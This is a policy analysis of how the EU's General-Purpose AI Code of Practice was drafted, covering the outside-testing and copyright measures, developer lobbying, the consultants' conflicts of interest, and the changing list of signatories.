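The second draft summarizes the answers. Developers in particular opposed strict requirements, arguing that the field of outside evaluation was still too new and that such assessments could be unnecessary and burdensome. They also feared that, in practice, companies might need an outsider's approval before releasing a model. Other participants strongly supported mandatory outside testing before release.

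Seeking a compromise, the chairs limited the requirement to cases where a developer could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the market, or where it lacked the expertise or information to assess a risk itself. To address the fear of prior approval, they let a company release a model even if it disagreed with its outside assessors, provided it recorded the disagreement in its report to the AI Office, which was due only at release. A company that made an honest effort but found no qualified assessor could rely on its own assessment and explain why.

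In the third draft, the chairs reversed the default and required outside assessment for every systemic risk that the developer had identified, unless the developer qualified for an exception. The main exception was for a model about as safe as, or safer than, another model already on the market. To qualify, the new model could not score higher on tests of relevant capabilities and risks, have additional capabilities or types of input and output, or create any foreseeable new way of causing serious harm. The older model had to have no known serious safety flaws, and the developer had to know enough about how it worked.

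A developer releasing a smaller version of its own flagship model could probably use an exception. It could not use one for a new flagship that outperformed all its earlier models, unless another company's model was at least as capable and the developer knew enough about that model. Under the draft, developers counted as knowing enough about their own models and fully open-source ones, but they would usually find it hard to learn enough about a competitor's closed model. The rule therefore applied most clearly to models more capable than any existing model, where outside testing is most valuable.

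The change was smaller than the table may suggest. Under both the second and third drafts, a model that added no new risk could avoid outside assessment, and the chairs dropped the separate requirement for developers that lacked the expertise to assess a risk. But the second draft required only "sufficient evidence" that a model added no risk, which gave companies much more room for interpretation than the detailed conditions in the third. The chairs were aware of this problem. In a note on a related measure, which let developers reuse earlier risk analysis, they warned that defining similar models too broadly could open "a big loop-hole".

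The same draft included some concessions to developers. The requirement would start only in November 2025, to give them time to find assessors, and they could refuse to work with anyone who would not protect commercially confidential information. The chairs also clarified that the assessor did not have to be the AI Office. A developer that found nobody suitable could go ahead without one, but had to account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

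The drafts also covered research after release, which was less controversial, and the chairs reported that few respondents had objected to this part of the first draft. In the third draft, the chairs asked signatories to give outside researchers free access for legitimate, non-commercial work on systemic risks, including access to versions of a model without some of its safeguards. Signatories could not retaliate against researchers who followed the rules. In return, the chairs dropped an earlier demand for "non-restrictive access" and let companies set stricter conditions for the more sensitive versions.

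### Who influenced the testing requirement

A representative of an AI governance non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the technology industry had pushed back against external evaluation, though much less strongly than against the copyright measures. CDT welcomed the third draft's external evaluation provision as an additional layer of scrutiny and wanted the chairs to keep it. Nobel laureates and other researchers also called for outside testing in an open letter on 25 June 2025, 15 days before the code was published.

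The chairs had included a version of the requirement in every draft from November 2024, so the letter cannot be the reason it was in the code. At most, the letter helped protect the requirement in the last two weeks, when the text was nearly finished. Around that time, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading US companies had exclusive access to the latest version. If so, those companies could object to specific wording, while most supporters of outside testing had to argue from the March draft.

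The chairs kept the requirement in the final text but narrowed it. The third draft called for independent assessments of systemic risk that included tests of the model, whereas the final text requires only that outside evaluators test the model. The exceptions for similarly safe models and for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator remain. The second exception could become important if evaluators remain scarce, because a signatory that has searched properly for an evaluator can release even a very advanced model without outside testing.

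The history of this provision is good evidence that developers could not dictate the text. The chairs had recorded the developers' objections in December, but in March they still made outside assessment the default for every identified risk. Developers did influence the exceptions, the timing and the rules on confidentiality, and the chairs acknowledged many of the developers' concerns in their notes. Some of those concerns were reasonable. A requirement to hire qualified evaluators can't work if there aren't enough of them, and an evaluator that leaks a company's secrets would make other companies less willing to cooperate.

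Outside testing also does little to make up for the change on discrimination. CDT pointed out that the third draft only required assessors to examine risks the developer had identified, not look for others. The final text also treats model evaluations as part of analysing risks the signatory has already identified as systemic. If a signatory decides that discrimination is not a systemic risk, the code does not require an outside evaluator to test for it.

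## The copyright chapter

Developers resisted the copyright measures much more strongly than they resisted outside testing. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the employers' federation Business Europe told a Swedish ministry in a paper that copyright was the "make or break" chapter because it concerned the data collection practices on which the models depend.

The third draft weakened most of the copyright measures, and the final text strengthened them again. Forty organisations representing authors, performers, publishers and producers still rejected it.

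### What the law left open

Developers train models on huge collections of text, images, music and video, much of it under copyright. Under EU law, anyone who copies a protected work needs the owner's permission unless an exception applies. The most important exception for developers comes from the EU's 2019 copyright directive and covers text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. It applies only if the developer has lawful access to the work and the owner has not opted out.

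A developer that can't rely on an exception needs a licence, so the meaning of "lawful access" and the forms of opt-out that count help determine which works it can use for free.

The code cannot settle these questions. In the final chapter, Peukert and Castets-Renard, the chair and vice-chair for copyright, state that following the code does not amount to compliance with copyright law, which is for the courts to interpret. The European Writers' Council's *EWC's Position on the GPAI Code of Practice and the Template* (2025) disputes even the starting point, calling it "most doubtful" that the exception covers the training of generative models.

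The chapter sets out what the AI Office will expect of signatories, so developers and the creative industries fought over its wording. *Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI code*, an analysis by the law firm Slaughter and May, attributes part of the code's two-month delay to the difficulty of satisfying both groups.

### How the measures changed

The table tracks six measures from the second draft onwards. Robots.txt is a file on a website that specifies which pages crawlers may visit.

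| Measure | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets from third parties | Reasonable and proportionate efforts to obtain assurances of legality and check them | Reasonable efforts to learn whether the collector's crawlers obeyed robots.txt | No measure |
| Lawful access | Reasonable and proportionate efforts to ensure it | No bypassing of paywalls and similar barriers when crawling | Much the same |
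| Pirate sites | Reasonable and proportionate measures to exclude widely known sites | Reasonable efforts to exclude sites recognised by European courts or authorities | Firm duty to exclude such sites |
| Opt-outs | Firm duty to obey robots.txt; best efforts for other signals | Much the same | Firm duty for robots.txt and for other signals that meet certain conditions |
| Infringing output | Best efforts to prevent it through training | Reasonable efforts to prevent repeated infringement | Appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards |
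| Complaints | About unauthorised use of specific works | About breaches of the code; no stated duty to act | About breaches of the code; duty to act within a reasonable time |

In March 2025, a coalition of rightsholders complained that the third draft often required only "reasonable efforts". STM, a trade association for academic publishers, published their *Joint statement on the third draft*. The complaint was accurate, but the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had already used "reasonable and proportionate efforts" for datasets and lawful access. The third draft also reduced what those efforts had to achieve, most clearly for datasets.

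Developers often train on datasets that others have collected. The second draft required a signatory acquiring a private dataset to ask the supplier about the copyright status of its contents and whether the supplier had lawful access to them, and then to assess whether the answers were plausible. If the signatory lacked sufficient assurances, particularly for public datasets, it had to study the dataset's description and a random sample of its contents.

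The third draft, published by the European Commission, required signatories only to try to find out whether a data collector's crawlers had followed robots.txt, for example by checking the collector's website. *From bad to worse*, a response from the picture agencies' association CEPIC, called this a "significant downgrade".

The chairs then deleted the measure. COMMUNIA, which campaigns for the public domain and users' rights, took part in the copyright working group. According to its *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the copyright chair told the last plenary session that he was considering deleting the measure because all groups had criticised it. But developers found the original checks too demanding, while rightsholders wanted proper checks restored, so the deletion suited developers much better.

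Rightsholders, developers and civil society groups all questioned the second draft's measure on lawful access, according to COMMUNIA's *2nd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Rightsholders thought that "reasonable and proportionate efforts" weakened a strict legal condition. Others feared that a duty to ensure lawful access would narrow the text and data mining exception, which arguably requires only that developers not obtain material illegally.

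The chairs replaced an earlier measure with the rule against bypassing technical barriers. The new rule is easier to check, but it doesn't help when a pirated copy is on an open website with no paywall to bypass, so the separate rule on pirate sites is important.

The first draft encouraged signatories to avoid sites on the Commission's piracy watch list. COMMUNIA objected in *Our analysis of the 1st draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* (2024) that the list consists of sites reported by interested parties and contains no findings of illegality. The chairs eventually chose instead sites that courts or public authorities have recognised as infringing copyright on a commercial scale. The final text also removed the phrase "reasonable efforts".

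Legal proceedings take time, and Rättighetsalliansen, a Swedish rights alliance, warned in its paper *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft* that developers could crawl every pirate site that no court or authority had yet recognised as one. The final text still has this gap, since it covers only sites recognised at the time of crawling. The European Writers' Council also objected that it leaves out pirate sites that don't operate on a commercial scale. Neither gap makes it lawful to copy from these sites.

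Through three drafts, the copyright chair argued that the code could require full compliance only with robots.txt, the one opt-out standard in wide use. Rightsholders and COMMUNIA thought this was inadequate. Only whoever controls a website can edit its robots.txt file, so a songwriter can't use it to protect a song on a streaming platform. A website also couldn't use it to refuse all crawlers that collect material for AI training without naming each one.

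In the final text, the chairs extended the firm duty to other machine-readable signals, such as a notice embedded in an image file. A signal counts if a European or international standards body has adopted it. Otherwise, it must be technically workable, widely used by rightsholders and generally agreed in EU-level discussions that include developers. The change benefited rightsholders, although developers could delay that benefit by withholding their agreement.

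The chairs made a smaller change in the other direction. Signatories must follow a new version of robots.txt only if the body responsible for the standard shows that developers and content owners can implement it.

The first draft encouraged developers to make customers promise to keep their products from repeatedly producing close copies of copyrighted works. Developers and civil society groups objected that Article 53 applies to models, not products built on them. COMMUNIA also feared that companies would install filters that block lawful quotation and parody.

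The second draft dealt with overfitting, which here means training a model so that it reproduces its training material too closely. The third draft focused on models that memorise works and repeatedly produce infringing copies. The chairs dropped this wording too, because "memorisation" has no legal definition. The final measure requires safeguards against output that unlawfully reproduces protected training material, even once.

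The third draft still required developers to prohibit infringing uses in their terms, except for open-source models. It weakened a separate duty on training, which had previously required "best efforts". Corporate Europe Observatory was therefore not quite right to describe the draft as replacing the prohibition on infringing uses with mere "reasonable efforts".

The second draft let authors complain that a developer had trained a model on their work without permission. The third draft limited complaints to breaches of the code and did not specify how developers had to respond. The coalition of rightsholders called this an "empty gesture". The final text requires signatories to act on complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, unless a complaint is manifestly unfounded or repeats an earlier one. Complaints must still allege a breach of the code, such as a crawler ignoring an opt-out.

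### Who has to prove what

In the papers that Corporate Europe Observatory saw, Google and Microsoft argued that the early measures would "reverse the burden of proof in relation to copyright law". A copyright owner who sues for infringement normally has to show that the defendant copied the work. The companies objected that they would instead have to prove their own compliance.

The second draft asked signatories to document the assurances they obtained about datasets and, unless they were small companies, the steps they took to ensure lawful access. But it did not change the burden of proof in court, and it stated that copyright law still applied in full. The companies therefore overstated their legal argument. Their practical concern was more reasonable, because a record of doubts about a dataset could help someone suing the developer.

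Developers also argued that some measures went beyond the AI Act. This argument was fairly convincing for the first draft's demands on customers, which the chairs removed. It is weaker for the model's own output, because the policy that Article 53 requires covers copyright law as a whole, not only opt-outs.

Critics outside industry included the economics think tank Bruegel (2025), which called the third draft "unnecessarily restrictive" on copyright but agreed that models should not reproduce protected works directly or train on pirated material.

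Authors objected to bearing the burden of proof. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, told Corporate Europe Observatory that developers had used writers' works without asking, "and now we have to prove they used it". Her colleague Nina George wanted developers to disclose every title they had used. She argued that without such a list, authors can neither file complaints nor check whether developers respect their opt-outs.

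The code was never likely to provide this list, because the public summary of training content has its own template. COMMUNIA's *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) described an early outline of the template, under which developers would name only the top 10% of the internet domains they had used, along with their main or large datasets. Rightsholders and civil society groups wanted complete lists, while developers opposed naming any of the domains they had scraped. According to the European Writers' Council, the template the AI Office presented on 24 July 2025 does not require developers to list individual titles.

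Suppose a novelist's book appears on her publisher's website, on a little-known pirate site and in a dataset that a signatory buys. The publisher can use robots.txt to keep the signatory's crawler off its own site. It can't edit the pirate site's robots.txt, and the chapter's ban on crawling pirate sites doesn't cover this site unless a court or authority has ruled against it. The chapter doesn't require the signatory to check the purchased dataset. The signatory may still be infringing her copyright, but she would struggle to find out whether it had used her book, or which copy.

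A rightsholder would at least be able to learn how the developer's crawlers work. The second draft required signatories to publish this information, and the third asked only for "reasonable measures" to make it available. The final version requires signatories to publish information about their crawlers and how they respect opt-outs, and to let rightsholders sign up for automatic updates. COMMUNIA was therefore wrong to write that it abandoned all commitments to public disclosure, though publishing a summary of the full copyright policy remains optional.

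### What participants saw before publication

It is unclear whether plenary members received the final copyright provisions before the closing meetings in early July 2025. They had seen copyright measures in all three drafts, so only the chairs' changes after March are in doubt.

COMMUNIA's account suggests that members heard about some of these changes without seeing the new text. At the last plenary session, the copyright chair said he was still considering deleting the dataset checks and the memorisation measure. According to CEPIC, the AI Office sent participants links to the published code on 10 July, but the text could have circulated earlier.

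Some developers may have seen the full final draft before other participants did. IAPP reported that a group of members of the European Parliament wrote that most developers had "reportedly" received it. The European Writers' Council said developers had it before the member states did. These statements make it plausible, but do not prove, that other participants went into the July meetings without the final copyright text.

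### The verdicts on the final text

Industry groups noticed that the chapter had become stricter. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, said the copyright section "has worsened" (Stieffatre, *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players*). It objected particularly to the provisions on complaints and opt-outs. The Business Software Alliance, which represents companies such as Microsoft and Adobe, was more positive and welcomed the reference to the EU's text and data mining exception. xAI later declined to sign the chapter.

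The European Writers' Council agreed that the wording was stricter than in earlier drafts and welcomed the measure on infringing output, but it rejected the code as a whole. On 25 July 2025, it called the code a fig leaf, said the code was too friendly to industry, and urged member states to improve it or object to it.

Five days later, 40 organisations published a wider rejection. IFPI's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025) lists them all. They include IFPI, which represents the recording industry; the Federation of European Publishers; the European Federation of Journalists; the International Federation of Actors; the film producers' federation FIAPF; CISAC, a worldwide network of authors' societies; CEPIC; and STM.

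The coalition denied that the code struck a "fair and workable balance" and described the outcome as a betrayal of the AI Act's objectives. It asked the Commission to revisit the code, the guidelines and the template for training summaries, so its objections extended beyond the copyright chapter. According to the European Writers' Council's *WE ALL can't support THIS* (2025), 40 organisations had already said in March that "no Code would be better" than the third draft.

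Culture Action Europe's *Final AI Code of Practice published* did not go this far, calling instead for "close and cautious monitoring" of how companies apply the code.

The rightsholders' response is a second test of whether helping to draft a text makes people accept it. The European Writers' Council had representatives in all four working groups, and the coalition described its sectors' contributions as extensive and detailed. The rightsholders still did not support the text, even though the chairs strengthened several measures after the March protests.

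The coalition's rejection of the code is weaker evidence against procedural legitimacy than it first appears, because the theory predicts acceptance only when people consider the procedure fair. The coalition said the drafters had "largely ignored" its feedback, and the European Writers' Council had complained about the procedure since November 2024. Rightsholders also had less reason than developers to compromise. They could not sign the code, accepting it would not have eased their dealings with the AI Office, and endorsing it might have weakened their position in later disputes over licences.

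## The charge that developers had privileged access

On 30 April 2025, a month after the last round of written comments closed, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published their investigation of the drafting. They argued that large technology companies had "structural advantages" from early on and used them to get a much weaker code.

The accusation combines three claims: developers had better access to the chairs than other participants, they used it to change the text, and the changes made the code worse. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a company can meet the chairs without persuading them, and a change it wanted can still improve the text.

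### What the two groups found

The two groups interviewed people involved in the drafting and analysed lobbying papers, some of them confidential. Several interviewees asked for anonymity. Those named include staff of Article 19, the European Writers' Council, the think tank Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. None of the named interviewees worked for a developer or the AI Office, and the Commission did not reply before publication. The investigation is therefore good evidence of how other participants experienced the drafting, but weaker evidence of what happened in meetings they could not attend.

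Its main finding concerns the provider workshops, to which some 350 organisations in the plenary had no access. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said they never received the promised minutes. The missing minutes are a more serious problem than the workshops themselves, because without them a charity has to guess what a developer told the chairs when it writes its next comment.

The two groups also criticised the tight limits on speaking in working-group meetings, where sources said the organisers sometimes avoided controversial questions. Voting on questions favoured people who could find allies, which was difficult because the AI Office did not give them a full list of participants. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for one but did not get it. She wrote down the names she saw on screen during meetings and looked them up afterwards.

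Participants also complained about short deadlines. The third draft came late and without warning, so participants could not set aside time for it. The European Writers' Council complained privately to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen about a "rushed procedure".

The deadlines were the same for everyone, but many civil society organisations had only one or two people following the whole process. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that groups that otherwise praised the drafting as inclusive similarly complained that its speed and the technical knowledge required made it hard to take part. The AI Office did not create this difference in resources, and the legal deadline of 2 May 2025 limited how much time it could give. It could have done more to compensate, for example by holding an early workshop for civil society.

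It held one only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 said the organisers told those attending that only minor changes were still possible. Participants who believed this had little reason to ask for anything substantial. The chairs later made larger changes, strengthening several copyright measures and partly restoring the duty to consider fundamental rights.

### The case for giving developers more access

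Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied that anyone had received "structural favouring" and said all participants could engage "through the same channels", according to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. His claim about equal channels is true of the surveys and working groups but not of the provider workshops.

The Commission could have made a better argument by citing the law. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) interprets Article 56 of the AI Act as giving developers the leading role and other groups a supporting one. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain told Corporate Europe Observatory that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise in which the AI Office included civil society, though the law did not require it to, and gave developers direct access to the chairs.

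There is also a practical argument for developers' access, which is that they have to carry out what they sign and know things about their models that the chairs could not easily learn elsewhere. Google Germany's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2024), an entry in the German parliament's lobby register, gives as a reason for taking part that the code should contain duties companies can implement.

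This argument works well for questions such as how accurately a company can estimate the energy used in training. It is weaker on whether large-scale discrimination counts as a systemic risk under the AI Act, because a developer has no more expertise on that question of law and policy than a human rights lawyer. Neither argument justifies withholding the minutes, which the AI Office had promised after deciding to hold separate workshops.

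Some in industry thought the process favored other stakeholders instead. In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" developers. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper from early 2025 in the same German register, describes the working groups as "led by members of civil society". This is misleading, because most of the chairs were academics and the AI Office selected all of them.

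Google was right that developers were outnumbered, since the companies invited to the provider workshops made up about one in twelve of the approved organisations. But the plenary never voted on the text, so being outnumbered mattered much less than it would have in a parliament. Some of the trade associations that took part also argued the developers' case.

Google's complaint is still relevant to whether the drafting procedure was legitimate. If the company meant it, one of the participants with the best access thought the procedure was unfair to developers, and it would be hard to argue that Google later signed because it had been treated fairly. However, a company seeking concessions also has an obvious reason to say that nobody is listening to it.

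### The last months

Critics disagree about when the procedure went wrong. Corporate Europe Observatory traced the problem to the early provider workshops. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a brief for the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre, says the Commission managed most of the drafting "skilfully", but cites experts from the working groups who said the Commission became much less open around the time of the third draft.

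Both accounts may be right. The rules gave unequal access from the start, but participants could follow the work through regular drafts and meetings. After March 2025, the chairs revised the text without publishing another draft, and outsiders had to rely on rumours and press reports.

In June, Nemitz and Oueslati accused the Commission of holding bilateral meetings with a few leading US companies and giving them exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz was a senior Commission official until he retired that year, so he may have had good sources. But the two men stated the claim as fact without describing their evidence.

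The European Writers' Council and members of the European Parliament made similar statements about the final draft, which makes the accusation more plausible. The 2026 paper by Gardhouse and colleagues repeats the concern but adds no evidence, since it cites only the June article and Amin Oueslati co-wrote both.

If the accusation is true, access to the current text gave developers a greater advantage than the earlier workshops did. They could have proposed exact wording for any clause they disliked, while everyone else was commenting on a draft that the chairs had already replaced.

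### The consultants

The two campaign groups also questioned the independence of the consultants who helped the AI Office. The French firm Wavestone led the consortium, which also included the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank.

The consultants prepared meetings and summarised written comments, work that could affect the code even though they did not write it. The chairs had only three weeks to deal with the comments on the first draft, so they might have missed an argument that a summary left out.

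Corporate Europe Observatory found that all three organisations had ties to developers:

| Organisation | Reported ties |
|---|---|
| Wavestone | Microsoft selected it in 2023 to help French companies adopt Copilot, its AI assistant, and gave it a partner award in late 2024. It also worked with Google's cloud business and was a partner of Amazon's. |
| Intellera | Accenture bought it in April 2024. Accenture calls itself a key partner of Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia. |
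| CEPS | Its corporate members included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Membership cost €15,000 to €30,000 a year and gave companies input on research priorities. |

Earlier press reports said that none of Wavestone's clients developed general-purpose models. This may be literally true, since a consultancy that helps French companies install Copilot may get its fees from those companies rather than Microsoft. But it still has a commercial interest in Microsoft's products selling well, and it could lose business if rules slowed their adoption.

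Under EU financial rules, the Commission should reject a contractor whose conflicting interests could stop it from doing the work impartially. The Commission had asked bidders for this contract to declare any conflict. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa in Finland, told the two groups that business ties are not automatically a conflict of interest and that the Commission has wide discretion. He wanted to know whether the consortium had declared its ties and how the Commission had assessed them.

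Wavestone declined to say what it had done for the AI Office, citing its customers' privacy, and did not answer questions about conflicts of interest. Intellera and CEPS did not respond.

On 4 June 2025, the two groups were due to complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions and can make recommendations but can't cancel a contract. Their reason, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), was that the Commission had not answered their follow-up questions. In *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, Kroet describes the complaint as focused on Wavestone and Intellera, part of Accenture. The groups argued that the Commission should have rejected both firms because they had a direct commercial interest in the rules for general-purpose AI.

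Two earlier cases suggest that the complaint was reasonable. In 2020, the European Ombudsman examined the Commission's contract with the asset manager BlackRock for a study on environmental and social factors in bank supervision. She concluded that the Commission should have been "more vigilant" about conflicts of interest, according to Agence Europe's *Commission should have been “more vigilant” in the ‘BlackRock’ case*. In 2023, during another Ombudsman inquiry, the Commission ended a consultancy's contract for a study of merger policy because people might think the results were biased. In both cases the contractor was to produce the study itself, whereas Wavestone and its partners supported independent experts who wrote the Code.

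No outcome of the 2025 complaint appears to have become public by December 2026. In spring 2026, The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* listed three open inquiries on AI, none about the consultants. Corporate Europe Observatory brought one of them, as it did the 2025 complaint, but that inquiry concerns technical standards for AI, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. Another concerns the code, after a member of the European Parliament pointed out possible discrepancies between it and the AI Act, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*.

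The case against the consultants remains unresolved. Their ties are well documented, but there is no public evidence that any of the three distorted a summary or kept a question from the chairs.

### Pressure from governments and companies

Much of the lobbying took place outside the AI Office's procedure. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, US vice-president JD Vance warned that European regulation could "kill" the technology. The same month, the Trump administration threatened tariffs against governments that taxed or fined American technology companies.

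In April the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission about the code. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, which cites a Bloomberg report, the Mission called the code excessively burdensome and pushed for a pause in implementing the AI Act. The Commission confirmed receiving the letter.

The letter came too late to influence the concessions in the third draft, which the chairs had published on 11 March. The earlier threats could have contributed to the concessions, but so could the Commission's own change of priorities. After the AI Act was adopted, the Commission moved towards cutting red tape and making Europe more competitive, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025). A week after Meta and Google criticised the code, Virkkunen promised in Paris that it would not create "any extra burden".

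Some European AI companies, including Mistral, also asked the EU to delay the AI Act by two years, but the Commission declined, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Mistral was not entirely hostile to regulation. Earlier in 2025, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had argued that Europe's main problems were its fragmented market and slow adoption of AI.

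In late May, the news service MLex reported that the Commission was itself considering a pause. Torchio and Goodger write that the Commission had considered one only in case of problems with the technical standards, and they partly blame its secrecy for the speculation. Still, the possibility of a pause could affect the negotiations over the code, because signing is useful mainly for complying with duties that are about to apply. A developer that expected the EU to postpone those duties had less reason to accept a text it disliked.

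### Why threats not to sign had force

A company that refuses to sign a voluntary code breaks no law and can't be fined for refusing, but its refusal creates problems for the regulator. The AI Office, which had about 140 staff in April 2025 (De La Feld, 2025, *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry*), would have to examine that company's own method of compliance separately. If several large developers refused, the code would also lose much of its value as a common benchmark.

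Because the code was voluntary, the chairs and the Commission had a reason to make concessions that a binding rule would not have given them. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures, so the drafters would concede just enough to get the companies to sign.

A developer can gain by threatening not to sign the code, even when signing is in its interest. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer expects the code to cost it €10 million a year, and proving compliance in its own way to cost €12 million. Signing would save it €2 million a year. But if it threatens to refuse unless the chairs drop a measure that costs €3 million, and they believe it, it saves another €3 million. The chairs don't know the company's real costs, so they can't easily tell whether it is bluffing, and they risk losing an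 important signature if they wrongly assume that it is.

Threatening not to sign gives a company leverage only while it might still sign. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, which left room for a deal. Nemitz and Oueslati, however, say Meta announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign. If the chairs considered that decision settled, they had little to gain from concessions to Meta. Google, which had cast doubt on its participation without ruling it out, was in a better position to bargain.

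Nemitz and Oueslati blamed the Commission for much of this. They argued that some in the EU measured the code's success by whether big companies signed it, because they wanted to appear friendly to innovation and calm relations with Washington. This made threats more effective by raising the value of each signature.

They argued that the Commission had more bargaining power than it realised, because it could adopt the code without the companies' signatures, possibly in a stricter version, and the companies would still have to obey the AI Act to sell in Europe. They also expected American courts to treat a failure to follow the code as evidence of negligence. That prediction is speculative, but the rest was a fair account of the Commission's powers in June 2025. It is less clear whether the Commission would have used those powers against American companies while the US government was threatening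 tariffs. A company that thought it would not could disregard the possibility of a stricter code being adopted without its signature.

### Staying in or walking out

Charities and rightsholders would not be signing the code, so they could not gain influence by threatening to refuse. They could threaten to leave the drafting process, but the chairs could finish the text without them, and a group that left lost its chance to comment.

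Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, left the drafting process on 2 April 2025. It said that the text had no safeguards for the right to information and that the technology industry had overwhelming influence on the process (Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European ‘AI Code of Practice’ negotiations*). Its director general, Thibaut Bruttin, said the third draft contained no concrete provision against the dangers AI poses to reliable information. De La Feld quotes him, in French, as adding that his organisation would not play the "useful idiots".

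Others shared the criticism but stayed in the process. An anonymous civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that groups allowed the drafters to "rubber stamp" the code by taking part, but that the minimum requirements might fall even lower if the groups left.

The chairs strengthened the provisions on fundamental rights after the walk-out, which gives some support to the decision to stay. But pressure for this also came from outside the process, since the European Parliament's negotiators on the AI Act had already protested to Virkkunen in their letter of 25 March. The walk-out may have added to that pressure by drawing attention to the draft, though no public evidence shows that it did.

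### From access to influence to a worse text

The claim of unequal access is well supported. The AI Office announced the provider workshops itself, and it gave other participants nothing similar until the third draft was out. The claim that minutes were missing rests on participants' accounts, and the claim that the final text was released early is plausible but unproven.

The evidence of influence is more mixed. Developers probably helped get discrimination moved off the main list of risks, but they failed to stop the requirement for outside testing, and the final copyright chapter was stricter than the March draft. It is also unclear how much of their influence came from the workshops. Google and Microsoft sent their papers to national governments, and the US government wrote directly to the Commission, all of which could have happened without the AI Office's provider workshops.

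Others besides developers lobbied outside the procedure. The Future of Life Institute (2024) declared in the German lobby register that it wanted the code to require testing by qualified, independent outsiders. Brando Benifei, one of the parliamentary negotiators who wrote to Virkkunen, told IAPP in July that the negotiators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, while developers had "obtained important concessions". As a politician, he had reason to claim credit, but his account fits the changes in the final text.

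Published minutes would make it easier to judge how much the workshops mattered. They might show that a company proposed wording that later appeared in a draft, or that the chairs rejected most of what they heard. The AI Office also gave up its best defence by not sharing them.

Whether developers made the text worse depends partly on what one thinks the code should do. Some concessions, such as protecting confidential information during outside testing, made the code more workable, though Corporate Europe Observatory treats nearly every weaker duty as a loss to the public. Deleting the checks on third-party datasets is harder to defend, because it left a large source of training material outside the copyright measures.

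Some critics of the procedure also liked parts of the final code. WITNESS saw progress in it but objected to a "closed-doors process conducted with industry" (WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*). Torchio and Goodger called the final text an "acceptable compromise", but regretted that it had lost the earlier drafts' whistleblower protections and that it let developers wait until a model's release to send the AI Office full safety reports.

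They also want the Commission to adopt formal rules for drafting future codes, with more transparency and fairer representation. EU law regulates how standards bodies write technical standards, but it largely leaves the drafting of codes of practice to the Commission. The AI Office could therefore decide who would meet the chairs, and it faced no clear legal penalty for failing to share the minutes.

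## The developers that signed in full

The Commission published its first list of signatories on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties in Articles 53 and 55 began to apply. The list had 26 names, according to Kroet's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed in full, while xAI had signed only one chapter and Meta had not signed.

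Those seven companies were still on the list in September 2026, but almost a third of the original 26 names had gone.

### How the list changed

| Version of the list | Names | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Early August 2025 | 26 | First list |
| April 2026 | 28 | Black Forest Labs and LINAGORA joined; re-inventa appeared in place of Re-AuditIA |
| 1 August 2026 | 21 | AI Studio Delta joined; eight names disappeared |
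| September 2026 | 21 | None |

The European Commission's first list was alphabetical and included some of the world's largest companies alongside little-known firms such as Accexible and Virtuo Turing. By April 2026 the Commission had added Black Forest Labs, a German company that makes image generators, and LINAGORA, a French open-source software company. It had also replaced Re-AuditIA with re-inventa, which may just be a change of name.

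By 1 August 2026, the European Commission's list had shrunk to 21 signatories. The eight no longer listed were Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. None is a well-known developer of general-purpose models.

In their 2026 paper, Gardhouse and colleagues give a total of 24, which matches none of these versions. They may have counted when only some of the eight had gone. The article they cite for this figure dates from July 2025, before the Commission had published any list, so it can't explain the discrepancy.

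Neither the Commission nor the eight firms appear to have explained the departures. The Commission accepts signatures from any "potential future provider" of a general-purpose model, so a firm could sign without having a model on the market. The AI Office may later have removed organisations that were unlikely ever to release one, which would explain why no major developer left and why the list was shorter just before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers.

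Signatories may withdraw at any time, and some small firms may have done so as the lenient first year ended. The Commission names only the signatories that agree to be listed, so a firm that is no longer on the list may still be a signatory.

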